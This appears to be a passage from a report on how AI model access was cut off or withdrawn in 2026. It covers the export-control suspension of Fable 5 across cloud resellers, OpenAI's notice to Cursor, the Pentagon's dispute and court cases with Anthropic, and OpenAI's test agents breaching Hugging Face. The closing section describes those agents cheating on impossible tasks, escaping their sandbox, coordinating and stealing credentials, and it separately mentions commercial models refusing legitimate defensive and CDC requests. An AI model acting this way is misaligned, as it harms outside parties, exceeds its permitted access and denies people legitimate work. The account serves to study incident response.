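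Anthropic would first have to find out about the breach, which is difficult if it never sees the requests. For Fable 5, it required access to them. GitHub (2026) told Copilot customers that Anthropic would keep their prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days to run classifiers that detect abuse, while the other Claude models in Copilot stayed under an agreement to retain nothing. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), from a content-marketing publisher, says the same condition applied on Bedrock and that Microsoft reportedly barred its own employees from using the model because of it. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy had "real costs for us with customers" but said it needed the data to study and counter jailbreaks. The policy gave Anthropic some ability to detect misuse in products that other companies sold. For a model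 without this condition, the cloud provider or the reseller may be the only company able to detect misuse.

### How the June withdrawal spread

Anthropic, Amazon and Notion all posted notices on the evening of the order. Converted to US Eastern time, they came in this sequence:

| 12 June | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter reaches Anthropic | |
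| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page reports both models suspended | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 pm | AWS reports that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 h 5 min |
| 11:04 pm | Notion reports that it has disabled Fable 5 | 5 h 43 min |

The times come from three services that copy companies' status pages: IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) and Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). The Notion time assumes that Pulsetic uses universal time, as Pingoru does. The times show when each company told its customers, and the cutoffs may have come somewhat earlier or later. Notion, whose product is built on Anthropic's model, posted its notice more than two hours after Anthropic did.

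Amazon's notice fits the hosted arrangement. It said Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models "for all users in all regions". Anthropic had the authority to withdraw the models, but Amazon had to carry it out. Amazon had little reason to refuse. It would have been running Anthropic's models without a licence, and if using a model from abroad counts as an export, as the Commerce Department maintained, Amazon might have been the exporter. But a cloud provider that did refuse could have kept the models running, at least for a while. *Total Recall*, a commentary by the research firm Forrester, considers how Anthropic might have barred only foreigners. It calls making sure that the companies hosting or reselling the model complied "a bigger challenge" than checking Anthropic's own users.

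GitHub sells Copilot as a finished product built on models that other companies run. In 2025 its documentation named Amazon, Anthropic and Google as hosts of the Claude models in Copilot, so a programmer's request might go to any of the three. GitHub announced on 12 June that it had suspended Fable 5 in every version of Copilot. Many customers probably noticed nothing, because Fable 5 was off by default in business and enterprise accounts and an administrator had to turn it on.

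The evidence on Microsoft's other products is weaker. The State of AI says Foundry lost Fable 5 at the same moment as Bedrock and Copilot, but cites no notice from Microsoft. Foundry certainly did lose the model, because Microsoft had advertised it there and Anthropic later promised to restore it. If the storefront arrangement was still in force on 12 June, Anthropic could have refused Foundry's requests at its own servers without waiting for Microsoft to act.

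Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and Outlook, had trouble finding out what had happened. HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026), a summary of a consultant's commentary three days later, reports that Fable 5 had disappeared for some users but that Microsoft had not confirmed it was permanently removed from the whole product. Access also varied between organisations and regions, and the model could be an optional preview that was off by default. An administrator who could not find it in the menu had to rule out a missing licence, an out-of-date app and a disabled setting before concluding that the US government was responsible.

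On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own developer platform, its chatbot and its two agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. It promised to restore the model on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible", according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. Notion closed its incident at 6:08 that evening, Eastern time, 18 days and 19 hours after opening it. Customers who had bought the model through a cloud provider may have waited longer than those who had bought it directly, even though the same order had cut off both.

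### What happened to work in progress

An agent normally sends a new request to the model for each step. When the developer refuses further requests, the agent's program keeps running until the next step and then receives an error. What happens afterwards depends on the program.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the request failed. *Error* (claudehowto, 2026) quotes two bug reports in which users received a "not found" error with the message "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8." Claude Code did not switch to Opus 4.8 for them. One user also complained that a repeating task kept stopping, and the other that the agent guessed instead of looking things up, but neither report establishes that the withdrawal caused these problems.

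Notion told its customers that Fable 5 was unavailable in their personal agents and that it would run custom agents set to Fable 5 on Opus 4.8 instead. The State of AI reports that, across the industry, running sessions failed and new requests "quietly" went to the older model. That was true of some products at most, since the Claude Code users saw an explicit error.

Customers notice when an error stops their work, but they may not notice when software silently switches to a model that may handle the work differently. For example, a company might have spent a month testing Fable 5 on reviewing supplier contracts and never tested Opus 4.8. If its software switched to Opus 4.8 without telling anyone, its lawyers would be relying on test results for a model they no longer used. Users of the July version of Fable 5 receive a notice when its safety filter blocks a request and Opus 4.8 answers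 instead, so the switch isn't silent in those cases.

The June withdrawal probably did little damage. Forrester notes that the model had been on sale for three days, so most large companies had not built it into anything important. It warns that the next withdrawal might affect a model that customers already depend on.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

A developer can also cut off a single reseller without a government order. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular AI programming tool. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had just bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice.

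OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) attributes the decision to a lack of trust. The company wrote that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor let it cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract permitted but would supply no new models during the notice period. It mentioned its forthcoming model Astra as a reason to take more care over who used its technology.

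Cursor would have kept running after the cutoff. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, wrote that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Cursor's users could choose among models from several companies, including Cursor's own. OpenAI allowed Cursor to end the service before November, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

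Even OpenAI's models would have remained partly available in Cursor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists the ways OpenAI suggested to keep using them. A programmer could enter a personal OpenAI key in Cursor's settings and pay OpenAI directly. That would have covered chat and ordinary agent requests, but not automatic code completion, agents running in the cloud, scheduled automations or the command-line version. Programmers could also install OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, as an extension inside Cursor. OpenAI was ending its contract with Cursor's owner while inviting Cursor's users to become its direct customers, and it could refuse any individual customer's key.

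OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of that month, and on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement to keep supplying its models for it. The deal covers the GPT-6 family, including Astra, and contains stronger protections on the use of the models and their output, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company disclosed the financial terms, and OpenAI has not explained what the protections are or why it changed its mind. Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses by TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public.

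The 76-day notice suggests that OpenAI did not consider Cursor's continued use of existing OpenAI models an emergency. Withholding new models was the only part of the August decision that seems to have taken effect, and it gave SpaceX a reason to negotiate.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

A year earlier, Anthropic had given Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor, much less warning. In the spring of 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. In early June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic was cutting off nearly all the capacity it supplied directly for its Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners.

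Windsurf kept some access to Claude by buying capacity from other companies that ran the model and letting users connect their own Anthropic API keys. When a developer stops supplying a customer directly, the customer may still be able to get the model through other companies, so a developer that wants a complete stop has to ask its cloud partners to refuse the customer too. The acquisition by OpenAI then fell through. Cognition bought Windsurf in July 2025, and Anthropic resumed direct supply.

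Both disputes began because the developer objected to the company's new or expected owner, not because of anything the product had done to its users. A customer choosing a programming tool would have had to predict a takeover to foresee the problem.

### Why a product with several models survives

Products like Cursor can switch suppliers much as the insurer's orchestration did, using a router, which is software that selects the model for each request. If a product handles a million requests a day and loses a model that answers 5% of them, it has to redirect 50,000 requests a day, which gives the remaining models about 5% more work. A product with only one model would have to redirect all million requests at once.

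The percentage can be misleading, because the lost 5% may include the tasks that the other models do worst. Forrester adds that models behave differently, so a company has to test its fallback before it needs one. It recommends listing every process that has one model's name written directly into its software, since these will fail when the name stops working. Companies also need to ask their suppliers the same questions, because a model might be part of a product that nobody in the company thinks of as AI.

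Having several clouds is a different kind of protection. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), a Greek report on the end of the controls, says that using many cloud providers does not protect a business from an official decision aimed at the model's developer. On 12 June a company with Fable 5 on both AWS and Google Cloud lost it on both. The backup has to be independent of whatever has failed:

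| Backup | The first cloud suspends the customer | The developer withdraws one model | The developer refuses the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model on a second cloud | Works | Fails | Works until the developer has that closed too |
| An older model from the same developer, on the same cloud | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Another developer's model on the same cloud | Fails | Works | Works |
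| Another developer's model on a second cloud | Works | Works | Works |

Opus 4.8 was a good enough backup in June because the Commerce Department had named only two models. An order covering everything Anthropic sold would have cut off Opus 4.8 too. Forrester suggests keeping a supplier from another region in reserve or running a model locally. But it thinks American companies would be wrong to just buy a foreign model, which would be subject to a foreign government and its export rules.

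The same routing keeps a harmful product running when one developer withdraws its model. If a reseller's tool is helping criminals, withdrawing the model may achieve very little unless the developer tells the other developers what it found.

### Planning for withdrawal

Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed in 2023 that developers prepare for such withdrawals with measures they called "deployment corrections". In a summary of the work, *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien (2024) explains that a developer can block particular users, limit how often they use a model, filter its output, forbid particular uses, or shut the model down. The developer should be able to combine these tools to deal with a small problem without cutting off every customer.

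The full proposal recommends that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams and plans for responding to incidents, and agree with downstream users that access may be restricted. For resellers, this last recommendation matters most. A developer that fears lawsuits from its customers may hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model, and a company that has never agreed to an interruption is unlikely to have planned for one. O'Brien therefore wants developers to define fallback options for customers in advance, and suggests that governments could require developers to keep control of access.

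Anthropic used several of these tools in the summer of 2026, but in an order that didn't fit the proposal. It began with a full shutdown because it had no way to block users by nationality. It then limited Mythos 5 by user, with an approved list on 26 June, and Fable 5 by capability, with a new classifier. Customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, but some learned this from an error message.

Standard contracts give suppliers broad rights to withdraw. Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend a customer over a security risk, a breach of its rules or a legal prohibition. Amazon's customer agreement has for years let it terminate immediately on notice if its relationship ends with a company whose technology it uses in the service, or to comply with a government request. OpenAI's contract with Cursor was more specific, setting a period for cancelling after a change of ownership and a limit on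 the length of notice.

These clauses protect the supplier's right to stop but do much less to prepare the customer, which O'Brien and his colleagues also asked for. Forrester advises companies to review their contracts and ask each supplier which models it uses, when it changes them and how it will tell the customer. It also warns that a developer under a government order may be legally barred from giving any notice. A contract cannot remove that risk, but it can require a reseller to keep a tested replacement, to pass on a withdrawal notice within a set time, and to make an agent stop and return an error when no approved model is available.

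## Claude in the Pentagon's classified systems

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June because customers' requests went either to its own servers or to cloud providers that did as it asked. The US military also runs copies of Claude on closed networks that the company cannot access. Early in 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, broke with Anthropic, partly, it said, because it feared the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic swore that it could not, and the government later dropped the claim. Two courts nevertheless disagreed on whether the department could lawfully label the company a security risk.

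### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon moved to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, in March 2025. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

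The companies that supplied Claude to the department had accepted a usage policy from Anthropic. By January 2026 this policy allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff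 to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the department exclude it as a danger to its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

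Amodei refused in a public statement on Thursday. At 3:47 pm on Friday, before the deadline had passed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received two formal notices, each under a different statute, on 4 March. The next day, the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks.

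### What officials thought Anthropic could do

The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. He dated it 2 March, three days after the public announcements. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting if the company felt someone had crossed its red lines. He called the model a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain back doors, and warned that it might get worse as Anthropic fed it new data. He did not explain how Anthropic could technically do any of this.

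Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December meeting that the department would have to phone the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. He said an unnamed Anthropic executive later questioned a defence software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael did not say that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

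A commander facing incoming missiles would have good reason not to want to wait for Anthropic to answer the phone. But the commander would have been waiting only to comply with the contract. Unless Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse that kind of request, the model would have responded even if nobody had answered.

### Why Anthropic had no remote switch

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered Michael's technical claims in a sworn declaration. He had spent six years at Amazon Web Services overseeing AI deployments for government customers, some in classified environments, according to AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*. "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'," he wrote, as quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). He added that Anthropic staff cannot log into a military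 system to modify or disable a model during an operation.

The way the department obtains and runs Claude makes this plausible:

1. Anthropic trains a model and delivers it to the department or to one of its main contractors.
2. The cloud provider and the department test the model and decide whether to approve it.
3. A contractor runs the approved copy in an air-gapped system, meaning one with no connection to outside networks.
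4. Military users send their prompts to that copy, and neither the prompts nor the answers go to Anthropic.

Anthropic could at least ask Amazon to revoke access on Bedrock, but in the classified system it would have to ask a contractor whose customer, the US military, wants to keep the model on.

The delivered model's weights also do not change with use, so it cannot drift as Michael feared. Anthropic cannot send it a small correction as a software company would. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department has to test and approve before anyone installs it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

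Ramasamy was testifying for his employer, which expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue if the ban stood. But the department and its contractors controlled the machines, so they could have found any remote connection or Anthropic login and shown it to the court. The department told the court it was auditing its Anthropic software for malicious intrusions, and Lin noted that its lawyers never claimed to have found any. The lawyers also offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model.

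That settles the question for the classified systems about as well as a court record can, but it remains open for other government offices. Some of them used the commercial version of Claude and may have been as exposed to a cutoff as Fable 5's customers were in June.

### Updates, contracts and refusals

Anthropic had no remote switch, but it still had other ways to influence what the military did with Claude. Suppose an analyst on the closed network asks Claude to build profiles of 10,000 Americans from their phone and shopping records, in breach of the usage policy. Anthropic could refuse to supply the next version, but the analyst would keep the current one. The contract would give Anthropic grounds to object, but the company probably wouldn't find out about the breach because it cannot see the prompts. Only a refusal that Anthropic had trained into the model beforehand could block the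 request itself, and nobody at the company would know that this had happened.

| Control | When Anthropic would have to act | Effect on the copy already installed | How the department can protect itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote shutdown | During the operation | None, because there is no connection | Keep the network closed |
| Withheld update | When a new model is due | Keeps working but becomes outdated | Line up another supplier |
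| Contractual limit | When it negotiates the contract, and again if it learns of a breach | None | Reject the term or buy elsewhere |
| Trained refusal | Before delivery | Declines some requests | Test before installing, and keep a second model |

In court, the government eventually focused on what Anthropic could do before delivery. It argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", so that a new version would arrive with hidden flaws or moral judgments the department had not accepted. Ramasamy's evidence about closed networks does not rebut this argument, because whatever Anthropic has trained into the weights stays in them.

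The department and its cloud providers guard against hidden changes by testing each new model. They give it prompts that imitate real missions and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and human responses. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that this was inadequate. But tests cover only the prompts that somebody thinks to try, so any developer's model could pass them all and still misbehave in some rare situation. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was that it distrusted the company.

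Open refusals are better documented than secret sabotage. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the commercial version of Claude rejected some of its prompts. The court record does not describe those prompts, but a disease researcher's questions about a dangerous virus can look much like a bioterrorist's. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to resolve the problem.

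A similar refusal on an air-gapped network could be harder to fix, because the isolation that prevents Anthropic from interfering would also prevent it from helping. If the model's weights caused the refusal, soldiers would have to do without that function until a new model passed its tests. This risk is a good reason for the military to test thoroughly for refusals and keep another company's model available, but a weaker reason to treat the supplier as a saboteur.

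### How long the government took to stop using Claude

The government, as the deployer, could stop using Claude without Anthropic's help, and some civilian agencies did so almost at once. On the Friday of Trump's post, the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, announced that it was suspending all Anthropic models on its AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its version of Claude the following Tuesday. By the end of that week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models, and Homeland Security officials had given instructions to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall.

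The military gave itself 180 days from the memo of 5 March, until 1 September, to phase out Claude. Switching off one copy of a model would not take that long, but the order also covered contractors' products, and the department presumably needed time to find and replace Claude in every system that relied on it. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Amodei had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

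The long deadline for replacing Claude fits poorly with the stated fear that Anthropic could disable it during a battle. If Anthropic had that power, publicly denouncing the company and then leaving its model in place for months would have been reckless. The department could reply that suddenly removing Claude from systems in use during a war would have been dangerous too. But an ordinary change of supplier would also have been slow.

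Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two designations, but did not require the department to keep using Claude. The other designation stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend it on 8 April. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military purchasing during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

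### Lin's ruling on the first statute

The designation Lin reviewed was made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law about suppliers to national security systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. On 27 August she ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in months of negotiation.

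Hegseth had also skipped steps that the statute requires. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that no such measures were available but did not discuss any, not even the obvious one, which was to stop buying Claude through normal procurement. The government conceded that his ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic had no statutory basis.

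Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for protected speech and by imposing the penalties without notice or a chance to respond. For the speech finding, she relied heavily on the officials' own words. Michael had written that the risk increased as Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said "I think we are very close here". Officials later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work. Lin did not believe that officials who feared a saboteur would behave this way.

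The government won some points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump's directive had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled in favour of several agencies that had taken no relevant action. She also accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on the second

Anthropic challenged the other designation separately, in the D.C. Circuit. Hegseth had made it under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes the law as rarely used. On 25 September a three-judge panel upheld the designation two to one. Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Neomi Rao joined it, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

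The majority did not find that Anthropic had a kill switch. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The judges considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. They also cited times when Claude had refused government users' requests, though Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

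This reasoning depends on the wording of § 4713, which uses the words "otherwise manipulate", whereas § 3252 refers to an adversary who may "otherwise subvert" a system. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, the department did not have to show malice. Both quotations from the majority come from Anthropic's later petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

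The argument is weaker on updates than on training. Ramasamy had sworn that Anthropic could provide updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, so the company could offer a new model but could not impose one. The argument is right that Anthropic controls how Claude behaves when it is delivered and trains it to refuse some requests. But every AI developer does the same, so this alone cannot distinguish a dangerous supplier from a safe one.

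The two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from largely the same events. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI. That does not fully answer Lin, who had relied mainly on Anthropic's public criticism of the department. Anthropic rejected the term and criticized the department at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell which one officials were punishing, but Michael's complaints about the press support Lin's view that the criticism mattered.

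The judges also disagreed with Lin about procedure. They found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. According to the petition, they treated any procedural shortfall as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that the determination, dated 3 March, did not reach it until 19 March. The company had gone to court ten days before that.

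Henderson dissented over the definition of a supply chain risk, almost certainly arguing that Anthropic did not fall within it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, apparently omitting a "not", since that argument would put her on the majority's side.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations. The government had told the appeals court in early September that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The government therefore needed to win only one case to keep Claude out of military work. The surviving designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in that work, but neither statute supports Hegseth's wider ban on all business with Anthropic.

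### Does a supplier have a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, made the argument more carefully. He said in an AFPI statement that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations.

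Thayer is right that a military needs to know in advance which orders its equipment will carry out. The department can buy elsewhere if it dislikes a supplier's limits, and neither ruling entitles Anthropic to remain its supplier. But "veto" is a misleading word for the two contractual limits, because Anthropic could not use them to block an operation and could not even see whether the department was complying with them. The word fits a trained refusal better, although nobody at Anthropic decides individual cases and the department can check for such refusals before it installs the model.

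The D.C. Circuit's decision gives the department a much stronger response than ending a contract. It can also bar its contractors from using a supplier in their military work, without proving that the supplier intends harm. Anthropic argues that the majority has turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The warning seems justified for AI developers, since all of them train their models and most supply new versions. Hegseth still had to find that no milder measure was reasonably available, but the majority accepted his finding, so that requirement may not restrain a future secretary much.

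Neither court decided whether the government can force a developer to supply a model without limits. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to do this but did not. A supply order might make Anthropic hand over an existing model, but the model would still refuse whatever the company had trained it to refuse. To remove those refusals, the government would have to make Anthropic's engineers retrain the model or find others who could. The courts also did not say how the department should treat a developer that accepts "any lawful use" in its contract but delivers a model that sometimes refuses lawful requests.

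Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not yet decided, so the designation remained in force.

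## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so it could have ended the tests without asking a customer, a reseller or a government. OpenAI began ending them on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. It did not learn until the next day that its own agents were the intruders.

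The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from the internet, and left out some of the safeguards that apply to customers to measure the models' full ability. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. They escaped the sandbox through previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software, then broke into Hugging Face's systems using passwords exposed online and weaknesses in those systems.

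METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents used an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

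### From the first warning to the shutdown

Most of these times, all in UTC, come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training first reach the internet through the software service; around this time an OpenAI team sees an agent with forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
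| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the software service and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents take the first confidential data from Hugging Face's production servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Agents' last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
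| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face and blocks new ExploitGym runs |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
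| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and related versions |

The time of the agents' last action comes from Hugging Face's technical timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The timeline starts on 9 July, but on 9 and 10 July the agents were still preparing, partly on other companies' systems. Some accounts, including Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), date the start of the attack to 9 July.

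Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs. Their investigation covered events up to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's response. The evidence for what OpenAI's staff did after that date comes mainly from OpenAI itself, although Hugging Face has published its own account.

### What Hugging Face could do

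Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion, though it might have done so earlier. According to noze, several layers of the company's defences produced warnings during the attack, but the system did not give them enough priority or connect them. The agents' last action came 57 hours and 36 minutes after they first took confidential data, and much of that time fell on a weekend.

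Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it closed the routes the agents had used to enter, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the stolen credentials. A victim can do all this without knowing who the attacker is. Zhu and Wang's "fence" also relies on the receiving service, which checks an agent's authority at the moment of action.

The work was laborious because the agents had collected many credentials and switched channels when blocked. The technical timeline excerpted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* counts about 17,600 actions, and staff had to find the few that had worked.

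Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Forlini identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. A company that relies on a hosted model for its defence may have its requests blocked during an emergency.

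Hugging Face could not stop the agents at their source because it did not know where they came from or which developer to contact. On 16 July it still could not say which model the attacker had used, or whether it was hosted or open-weight.

### What only OpenAI could do

Only OpenAI could end the agents' runs, close their route to the internet and restrict access to the model. Hugging Face's measures protected its own systems, but the agents had also broken into accounts elsewhere. Forlini reports that OpenAI counted four, each on a different public service. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests took control of part of the company's infrastructure. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model and used material that earlier agents had left behind.

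METR found that a large share of the agents' runs stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and it does not know why. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so it almost certainly did not end the runs in response. Hugging Face may therefore have faced fewer agents by the time it cut them off, and its defences may be only part of the reason the attack ended.

When OpenAI did respond, it could make changes that no outsider could. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories (storage areas) they had used for messages. Later that day, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym and cut the research environment's outbound connections.

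Shutting down the model took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was off, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. Two days later, it stopped all training and use related to the model, including models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more version, a little-used one that it had missed in the earlier count. OpenAI needed several attempts to find every copy, even though it was working entirely on its own systems.

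### Where the time went

The formula from the insurer's case needs a first harmful action. If the clock starts when the agents took the first confidential data from Hugging Face, OpenAI's time to stop looks like this:

| Part | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | First data taken, 11 July, 04:38 | Alert at OpenAI, 19 July, 12:03 | 199 h 25 min |
| Decision and transmission | Alert | Staff start stopping runs, 17:37 | 5 h 34 min |
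| Execution | 17:37 | New runs blocked, during 20 July | At most 30 h 23 min |

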